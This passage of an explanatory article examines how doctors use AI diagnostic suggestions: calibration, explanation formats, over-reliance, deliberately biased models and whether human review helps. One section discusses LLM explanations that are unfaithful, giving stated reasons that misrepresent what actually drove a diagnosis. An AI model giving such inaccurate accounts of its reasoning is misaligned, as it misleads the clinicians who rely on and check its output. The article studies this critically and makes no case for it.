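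### Confidence scores and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool's performance across many patients. A confidence score is a probability for one suggestion. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the suggestions are right, so that of 100 suggestions marked 80% likely, about 80 are right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{score}=p)=p$$

for every score *p* that the software gives.

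To check this, a hospital can group past suggestions by score and count how many in each group were right. This takes many cases, because even perfectly calibrated software could easily, by chance, be right on anywhere from 72 to 88 of 100 suggestions marked 80%. A doctor who has seen only 20 of them could easily find that anywhere from 12 to 19 were right, so personal experience is a poor way to find out whether "80%" really means 65%.

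Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 10% of patients have a disease, software that gives every patient a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the doctor work out which patients have it.

Calibration can also fail when software is used in a new place. Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a disease, and the software correctly gives patients with certain findings an 80% chance of having it. Those findings have multiplied the odds of disease by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a 31% chance. Unless someone has adjusted the software, it will still show 80%, which is one reason for hospitals to test a tool on their own patients.

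### Why a calibrated score can mislead

An overall average can hide large errors in particular groups. For example, software might give 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If 63 of the 70 patients under 65 have it (90%) and 17 of the 30 older patients do (57%), the software looks perfectly calibrated because 80 of the 100 have the disease. But its score is too low for the younger patients and far too high for the older ones.

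*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, found that 62% worried about AI reproducing human biases. It describes a well-known algorithm that used healthcare costs to decide which patients were at high risk. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing extra care. Because costs are a poor measure of illness, such an algorithm could predict costs accurately for both groups and still be badly wrong about how sick patients are.

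A score can mislead about a single patient even if it is calibrated in every group that has been checked. One of the Singapore doctors gave the example of a patient recovering from pneumonia. The program highlights the shadow on the lung even if it is much smaller than on the last X-ray. A score of 80% might be right across all patients with a similar shadow but far too high for this one, because it doesn't take into account the recovery that the doctor knows about.

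A confidence figure from an LLM needs even more caution, because an LLM can write "90% confident" without calculating any probability. The figure may still be informative, but the hospital has to check it against real outcomes, as it would any other score.

### Three kinds of explanation

Clinicians who ask for transparency usually want reasons. Software can highlight the inputs that influenced its result, for example with a heat map on an X-ray. This shows which area mattered, but the doctor still has to work out why. An LLM can instead write a chain of reasoning from the findings to one diagnosis. It can also write a differential diagnosis, which lists possible diseases with reasons for and against each.

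In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) show how much the written formats can differ, using the case of a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans found a mass in the eye socket, masses in her liver, swollen lymph nodes and changes in her spine. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread.

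When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, it linked the long-standing blindness to a disease that began in the eye and gave the right answer, melanoma. When they asked for a list of diagnoses with explanations, it put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma and three other diseases, and left out melanoma. Most of its reasons were sensible. For example, it rated lymphoma less likely because lymphoma wouldn't typically spread so widely to the liver and spine. A doctor could check every entry, find little to object to, and never think of melanoma.

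### Testing explanation formats on radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues then compared the formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two scans, and typed an answer instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one kind of output from GPT-4, and they left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

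| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses, with reasons | 30 | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of the five) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis, with a chain of reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

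Only the chain of reasoning produced a clear gain. It beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the gain than for that reason behind it. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of reasoning also changed its answers, and it got one more case right than with the plain request. Each case counts for five points, so this could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. The chain of reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, its advantage over the single diagnosis was no longer statistically significant.

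The researchers also examined just the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, radiologists scored 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the chain of reasoning, and the chain of reasoning had no significant advantage. In reply, Spitzer and colleagues make the fair point that this check removes the cases where advice made the most difference. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases qualified, and GPT-4 was probably right in all of them, so the check barely tests whether radiologists catch errors.

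The best evidence on catching errors comes from the cases that GPT-4 got wrong. Radiologists who saw the chain of reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for those who saw the list and 25% to 31% for those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format. The list seems to have made errors harder to reject, perhaps because five named diseases look like a complete set. There is no sign that the chain of reasoning made errors easier to reject than hardly any explanation did.

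GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. Anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would therefore have raised their scores, even if it did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the software is biased

An older trial, described by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested what happens when clinicians should not follow the software. Clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the trial covered 13 US states and assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

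Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations, which were based on the patients' images, showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction. Perhaps few noticed, or those who did assumed that the software had found something they couldn't see.

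The two studies tested different things, so their findings on whether explanations work don't necessarily conflict. Jabbour and colleagues used highlighted images, which a clinician has to interpret, while Spitzer and colleagues used written arguments, which a doctor can compare with the case point by point. The participants in the Jabbour trial were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read fewer scans than radiologists do. More importantly, Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy separately for biased models, while the 12.2-point gain in the radiology experiment is an average over 20 cases, including the 16 that GPT-4 got right.

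Both results are consistent with the idea that explanations help when the software is right but offer little protection when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* similarly found, across 45 studies, that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. Neither experiment involved real patients, and a written argument from a newer model might do better.

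### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' trial at least showed what the biased models relied on. A written explanation from an LLM may not, because the LLM generates its reasons as text, and that text need not describe what determined the diagnosis. An explanation that does describe it is called faithful.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, studied what determines a diagnosis without relying on the model's own account. They split each case into separate findings, such as a symptom or a past illness, and showed the model different combinations of them. Each time, they measured its margin *v*, which is how strongly it preferred one diagnosis over the closest alternative. For two findings *a* and *b*, the joint effect beyond what each contributes alone is

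$$I(a,b)=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\text{neither})$$

Suppose the diagnosis is asthma and the findings are wheezing and no recent travel. If the margins, which are invented here, are 0 with neither finding, 1 with wheezing alone, 0.5 with no travel alone and 4 with both, the joint effect is 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. A doctor would expect a joint effect of about zero, because not having travelled recently isn't evidence of asthma.

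The researchers tested five fairly small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong effects from one dataset and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group of 20 that the researchers had marked as suspicious because they involved absent findings. In some of these, the absence of recent travel increased support for asthma or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Because the sample deliberately included suspicious effects, 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common such errors are.

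Liao and colleagues also removed findings to see whether the diagnosis changed. In one case of myasthenia gravis, they removed a family history of the disease from the record. One model's margin fell sharply but its first choice stayed the same, while another model switched to a different disease. Family history is relevant, but a doctor would want to know that the diagnosis depended on it so heavily. In a case of inguinal hernia, details about the skin had implausible effects in combination with other findings, but removing them did not change the ranking.

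The audit shows how a model's written explanation could be unfaithful, but not how often this happens, because it did not compare these effects with explanations the models wrote. A model could explain its diagnosis of asthma by the wheezing alone, which any doctor would accept, when a good part of its preference for asthma came from the absence of travel. Confirming that the diagnosis was correct wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the researchers' tests, the models ranked differently on accuracy than on how much they relied on sound evidence.

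A doctor can try a simple version of this test by removing the finding cited as decisive and asking the software again. If the diagnosis stays the same, that finding may not have been decisive, although the other findings may be enough to support the diagnosis.

An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates how the model reached its diagnosis, can still help a doctor with an individual patient. If its facts are correct and its argument is sound, it supports the diagnosis anyway. Faithfulness matters more when a hospital wants to predict how the model will perform on many future patients. For example, a model that relies on the fact that a patient hasn't travelled will fail when no sound argument supports its answer.

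### Asking doctors to judge each suggestion

Researchers at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan tried to improve doctors' judgement of the software without adding any explanation (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*). They aimed for "trust calibration", which means matching a doctor's trust to the software's actual reliability. Twenty physicians read 20 patient histories, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from a program called AI Monshin. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis.

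The question didn't improve accuracy. Physicians who had to answer it got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). With only 20 physicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the physicians said so 87% of the time, but when it didn't, they noticed only 36% of the time. Overall, they were right in 61.5% of cases, not much better than the 50% they would have achieved by always saying yes. They had no information about the program's accuracy.

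When physicians judged the list correctly, they got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better trust calibration could improve diagnosis. The causation may run mostly in the other direction, since a doctor who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list.

### A framework that reports fewer overrides

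Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report a much larger effect, although no clinician in their study overrode anything. They say that a framework combining confidence scores with transparency reduced clinicians' overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%.

The researchers took 6,689 old cases of cardiovascular disease from a Boston hospital and had an LLM, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each. The LLM also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then decided whether to accept the diagnosis:

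$$\text{score}=w_c\times\text{confidence}+w_s\times\text{similarity}+w_l\times\text{length}$$

The study scored each diagnosis partly on how closely its wording matched the diagnosis the hospital had recorded, and partly on length, with higher scores for answers of 30 to 100 characters. It counted a diagnosis as overridden if the score was below a threshold. The score's weights and the threshold depended on the LLM's rating of its own transparency.

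The fall from 87.64% came from adjusting these settings and refining the model. With a low enough threshold, the formula would override nothing. Confidence carries 40% to 60% of the weight in the formula, so high confidence was bound to mean fewer overrides. The study nevertheless presents the low override rate for diagnoses with 90% to 99% confidence, only 1.7%, as evidence that clinicians accept confident predictions.

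The formula can even accept a diagnosis that has almost nothing in common with the recorded one. At moderate transparency, the weights are 0.6 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.1 for length, and the threshold is 0.65. A diagnosis with a confidence value of 0.9, a similarity of 0.1 and a suitable length scores 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.67, so the formula accepts it. Doctors couldn't use the formula for a new patient, because it requires the recorded diagnosis as an input. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the transparency ratings came from the model, and plan to compare the formula's decisions with those of real physicians.

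Even if real clinicians had made 54 fewer overrides per hundred suggestions, this wouldn't show that their decisions had improved. Suppose software makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are right. Clinicians accept 45 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so they override 50 and make the correct decision 80 times. The hospital then adds a more persuasive explanation to each suggestion, and clinicians accept 58 of the right ones and 32 of the wrong ones. Overrides fall from 50 to 10, but correct decisions also fall, from 80 to 66.

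## When clinicians accept, reject or change a diagnosis

A clinician relies on software appropriately when they accept a correct suggestion or reject a wrong one. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) ran an online experiment with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong, and counted how often participants accepted or rejected the correct and wrong ones.

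| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong recommendation | 374 | 374 | 748 |
| Total | 942 | 486 | 1,428 |

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. (Some of them had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Leaving these out makes little difference.)

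### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Participants in this experiment accepted 66% of recommendations overall and, coincidentally, made the right decision 66% of the time. With the same acceptance rate, 82% of their decisions would have been right if they had accepted all 680 right recommendations and 262 of the 748 wrong ones, but only 14% if they had accepted all the wrong recommendations and 194 right ones.

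In real care, nobody knows in advance how many suggestions are right, which makes the rate even harder to interpret:

$$\text{acceptance rate}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

The acceptance rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, *a* is the share of right suggestions that clinicians accept, and *b* is the share of wrong ones they accept. If software is right 90% of the time and clinicians accept 70% of its right suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 66%. The rate is also 66% if the software is right 40% of the time and clinicians accept 90% of its right suggestions and 50% of its wrong ones.

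Clinicians who are asked how much they trust each suggestion may still accept wrong ones. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of them.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, define the terms differently. Over-reliance means agreeing with the software with little or no reflection, and under-reliance means disagreeing with little or no reflection. By this definition, a radiologist who accepts even a correct suggestion without looking at the image is over-relying. This is arguably closer to what people worry about, because the same radiologist would probably accept a wrong suggestion too. But reflection is hard to measure. In their experiment, 92 radiologists each read 15 mammograms with AI suggestions,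 about a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong.

Clinicians may also accept only part of a suggestion or delay acting on it, as intensive care clinicians did with an AI's treatment advice in earlier research that Choudhury and colleagues cite. A clinician who accepts a correct suggestion may already have had the same diagnosis in mind, in which case the software added nothing. To tell whether the software contributed, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the suggestion.

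### When doctors and software disagree about an ear

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Seoul: three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents. Each doctor classified 100 eardrum images as chronic otitis media (in this study, a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later, they read the same images in a different order, with the software's diagnosis on the screen. The software diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

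The doctor's original diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. The researchers counted a suggestion as accepted if the doctor's second diagnosis matched it.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Suggestion accepted | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| Right after accepting | 48 | 152 | 179 | 379 |
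| Suggestion rejected | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) | 104 (21%) |
| Right after rejecting | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |

Doctors ended up with the right diagnosis in 412 of the 499 disagreements. They rejected the software's suggestion 104 times, and were right in 33 of those cases and wrong in 71. The published counts imply that the software was right in 64 to 69 of the 71. In the rest, both were wrong, which is possible because there are three answers to choose from. If doctors had accepted every suggestion, they would have lost the 33 right diagnoses but gained 64 to 69, for a total of 443 to 448, or 31 to 36 more than they achieved.

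The doctors could spot errors fairly well. Among the suggestions they had originally disagreed with, they accepted about 85% of the right ones and only about 30% of the wrong ones. That would be very useful if half of the disputed suggestions were wrong. But about nine in ten were right, so rejecting even 15% of the right suggestions did more harm than catching the wrong ones did good.

If the doctors had accepted every suggestion, nearly all of the extra right diagnoses would have come from the junior residents, who reached the right diagnosis after only 8 of their 48 rejections. The professors were more willing to reject the software, but accepting everything would have given them only two or three more right diagnoses. For the senior residents, the change would have been between four fewer and two more. Experience also seems to help people resist wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively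 Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced primary care doctors did. However, the comparison of residents and professors included only three professors, and with the software's help the senior residents were more accurate overall (93.8%) than the professors (89.7%).

In 46 of the 1,300 readings, doctors changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The software agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of these, so the doctors were not following it when they made those changes. The professors made 15 of the 46 changes. At most two of the 15 can have come from following the software, because the professors accepted only two wrong suggestions in all their disagreements with it. These counts give little support to Yi, Chae and colleagues' suggestion that automation bias may have affected even the professors, some of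 whom changed a right diagnosis of "neither" to a disease.

The other changes probably reflect ordinary inconsistency. The median reading took three seconds in both sessions, and doctors who look at a borderline image twice don't always give the same answer. So some of the 384 errors that doctors corrected in the second session might have disappeared without the software, also because the residents had three more months of experience by then.

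The same problem affects other studies that compare readings with and without AI. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries, and 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) were right without an LLM's help but wrong with it. The paper treats these as signals of automation bias. But most were in borderline categories, where doctors would be most likely to change their answers even without advice.

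### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who sees a wrong suggestion from software and then gives the same wrong diagnosis may have followed the software. The doctor might also have made the same mistake alone, because a misleading case can lead to the same error with or without the software.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation in which thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. The cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses and further questions, but the doctor could see these proposals only in a random selection of consultations.

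| Doctor's first diagnosis matched | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| A right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong but hidden, doctors still made the same mistake in 40.4% of consultations. This is the right baseline because a hidden suggestion could not have influenced the diagnosis. One reason for the overlap is that the assistant's only input was the conversation. If a doctor pursues the wrong disease and asks only about its symptoms, the answers may lead the assistant to the same disease. When wrong suggestions were visible, doctors' diagnoses matched them 29 times. At the 40.4% rate, about 21 of those matches would have happened anyway, so the display may have caused about eight.

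Even those eight are uncertain. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors matched wrong suggestions 17 percentage points more often when they could see them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points less often to 36.8 points more often (P = 0.09). The simulation contained only 98 wrong suggestions, and it would have needed roughly 140 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The result is weak evidence that visible suggestions cause over-reliance, and it does not rule out that effect.

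Doctors seem to have been more readily persuaded by right suggestions than by wrong ones. Showing them the suggestions raised the share of diagnoses that matched by about the same amount whether the suggestions were right (18 points) or wrong (17 points). But doctors who couldn't see the suggestions already agreed with most of the right ones, so there were fewer left to persuade. Of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed, roughly half seem to have moved to a right suggestion and just over a quarter to a wrong one. These are rough figures from small numbers.

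The assistant did more good than harm overall, because its suggestions were right more often than wrong. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 75% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 65% when they could not. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. No doctors were allowed to look anything up, so the assistant may add less in a real clinic. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

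Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. These differences may partly reflect how the researchers measured difficulty. They used the unassisted doctors' accuracy in the same simulation, with about three unassisted consultations per case. Every unassisted doctor probably got the "easiest" cases right, so the assisted doctors could only do equally well or worse. It's still plausible that help matters most in hard cases and that suggestions can distract a doctor from an obvious diagnosis.

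*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured the effect of wrong advice by adding deliberate errors. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned physicians in Pakistan to receive either ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice on six written cases or advice with errors in three of them. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. The AI suggested motor neurone disease (ALS) for a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. It cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the information the physicians received.

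Among the 44 physicians, those given accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. The difference is clear here, but it measures something broader than in the Spanish simulation because the comparison group had good advice instead of none. It therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of useful help. Bihorac notes that the trial also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

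### When outcomes contradict the software

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians notice a tool's mistakes from what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who described themselves as doctors. Participants treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

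Patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After the last patient, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment: useful drug | Second experiment: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
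| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels would have made them look more accurate than they were. Participants gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. Participants could see that the labels made no difference only by comparing patients in the two groups who had received the drug. Similarly, if doctors in a hospital test and treat flagged patients more thoroughly, those patients' better results could seem to confirm the flags.

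This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. Participants may have counted the patients who recovered after taking the drug (about 16 in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other) and ignored how many recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

They suggest that the doctors may have shown the same bias as everyone else, or may have sensibly deferred to a classification when they knew nothing else. Doctors usually have good reason to trust an established system over their impressions of a few dozen patients, and nobody had told them that this one was untested. The second interpretation can explain why they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. It explains the ratings less convincingly, since participants gave them after seeing all 60 results. It also doesn't explain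 why they thought a useless drug worked.

Online experiments like this can show that a label changes judgement, because the researchers control everything else, but not how often this happens in practice. Doctors in practice know the disease, examine the patient, and can ask a colleague or order a test, and their mistakes have consequences for someone. They also rarely learn the outcome within seconds, which could make it harder to notice that software is wrong. Vinas and colleagues relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors, as Choudhury and colleagues did for their nurses and physicians. Since every participant saw labels from an AI, the experiments don't show whether doctors would have trusted the same labels less if they had come from a person.

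Feedback has limits even when people pay attention to it. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and awarded or deducted points. Someone who learns from this that a tool is wrong half the time knows to be careful, but still has to work out whether the next recommendation is wrong.

### Whether a human reviewer makes good software worse

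Few studies of doctors working with LLMs have been available to pool so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers research published up to June 2025 and includes ten eligible studies, only two of which provided comparable figures on diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right as doctors alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. If doctors alone are right in half of cases, the true ratio can't be higher than 2.

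Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a clearer gain of 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues estimate that the result in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. They also found that doctors with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their reasons are that people tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose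 the skill they need to check it. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030. Two of the four authors have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Their main evidence is a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, most of them outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, people working with AI in these experiments did moderately better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). The ear study shows the same pattern. Doctors were right in 64% of readings alone and 90% with the software, while the software alone was right about 95% of the images. So the same evidence gives hospitals some reason to prefer doctors with software to doctors without it.

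Better software does not by itself make a reviewer harmful. What matters is who is right when the reviewer rejects a suggestion:

$$\text{accuracy with review}=A+r\,(h-m)$$

*A* is the software's accuracy alone, and *r* is the share of its suggestions that the reviewer rejects. Among the rejected suggestions, *h* is the share for which the reviewer's diagnosis is right, and *m* is the share for which the software's was right. In the ear study's disagreements, *h* was 32% and *m* was between 62% and 66%, so review lowered accuracy. A doctor who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve on it by rejecting only suggestions they have good reason to think are wrong.

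As software becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to improve on its diagnoses. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions and 950 are right. A reviewer who corrects 20 of the 50 errors raises accuracy only if they wrongly reject fewer than 20 of the 950 right suggestions, or about 2%. If 990 are right and the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 errors, they must wrongly reject fewer than 4 of the 990, or about 0.4%. The doctors in the ear study went against about 8% of the software's right diagnoses.

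Doctors often know things that the software doesn't, but most experiments remove this advantage by giving both the same image or written case. In the ear study, doctors judged a single still image, whereas in a clinic they would move the endoscope and ask about the patient's hearing. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, but argues that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

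Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, stress that models can fail on patients who are rare in their training data. Their example is software trained on wrist X-rays from people of all ages, which can fail badly on children, whose bones still have growth plates. A doctor who knows that the patient is seven years old has good reason to reject a suggested fracture. But software could also use the child's age, or warn that the patient is unusual. The doctor's advantage will shrink as programs gain access to more of what doctors know. Robert Wachter, a physician who has publicly disagreed with Emanuel and colleagues, accepts in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case. He objects that they neglect what else physicians do for patients.

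Some studies have found that doctors and AI diagnose better together than either does alone. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that combined a clinician's diagnoses with an LLM's. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Combining the two can help only when they make different mistakes. In the Spanish simulation, doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time, which limits how much even an ideal reviewer could add.

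Another argument for human review is based on accountability rather than accuracy. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). In their view, software can't take responsibility for weighing a patient's circumstances or accepting a risk. This is a good reason for a doctor to discuss the diagnosis with the patient and decide what to do about it, but a weaker reason to let the doctor overrule the software's diagnosis if doing so makes errors more common.

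Defenders of review also say that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a reviewer may catch the rare error that would kill someone. For example, if review lowered accuracy from 95% to 93% but prevented one fatal error in every 1,000 suggestions, it would also add 20 wrong diagnoses per 1,000. Review would clearly be worth it if those 20 were minor and corrected at the next visit, but probably not if two of them were missed cancers. The ear study and the Spanish simulation counted all errors equally, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

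Some evidence from real care comes from the Kenyan clinics, where more than half of the LLM's harmful recommendations reached the final notes, at least in part. Clinicians may have recognised the danger in some of the others or simply ignored them, as they often ignored the LLM's advice.

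## From suggestion to tests, treatment and legal liability

A four-month-old boy came to a Penda Health clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, who examined him, thought he had a cold. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a yellow box then appeared on the screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicines. The boy may still need surgery.

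Each step needed more evidence than the one before. A fast heartbeat in a feverish baby usually comes from the fever, so it would be a very poor reason to prescribe heart medicines, but it is reason enough to use a stethoscope, which takes a minute and can't hurt him. A clinician can also respond to a suggestion by recording the diagnosis or by seeing the patient again later.

### How much evidence an action needs

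In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a simple rule for when to treat. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't, and *p* the probability of disease. Treatment does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90%.

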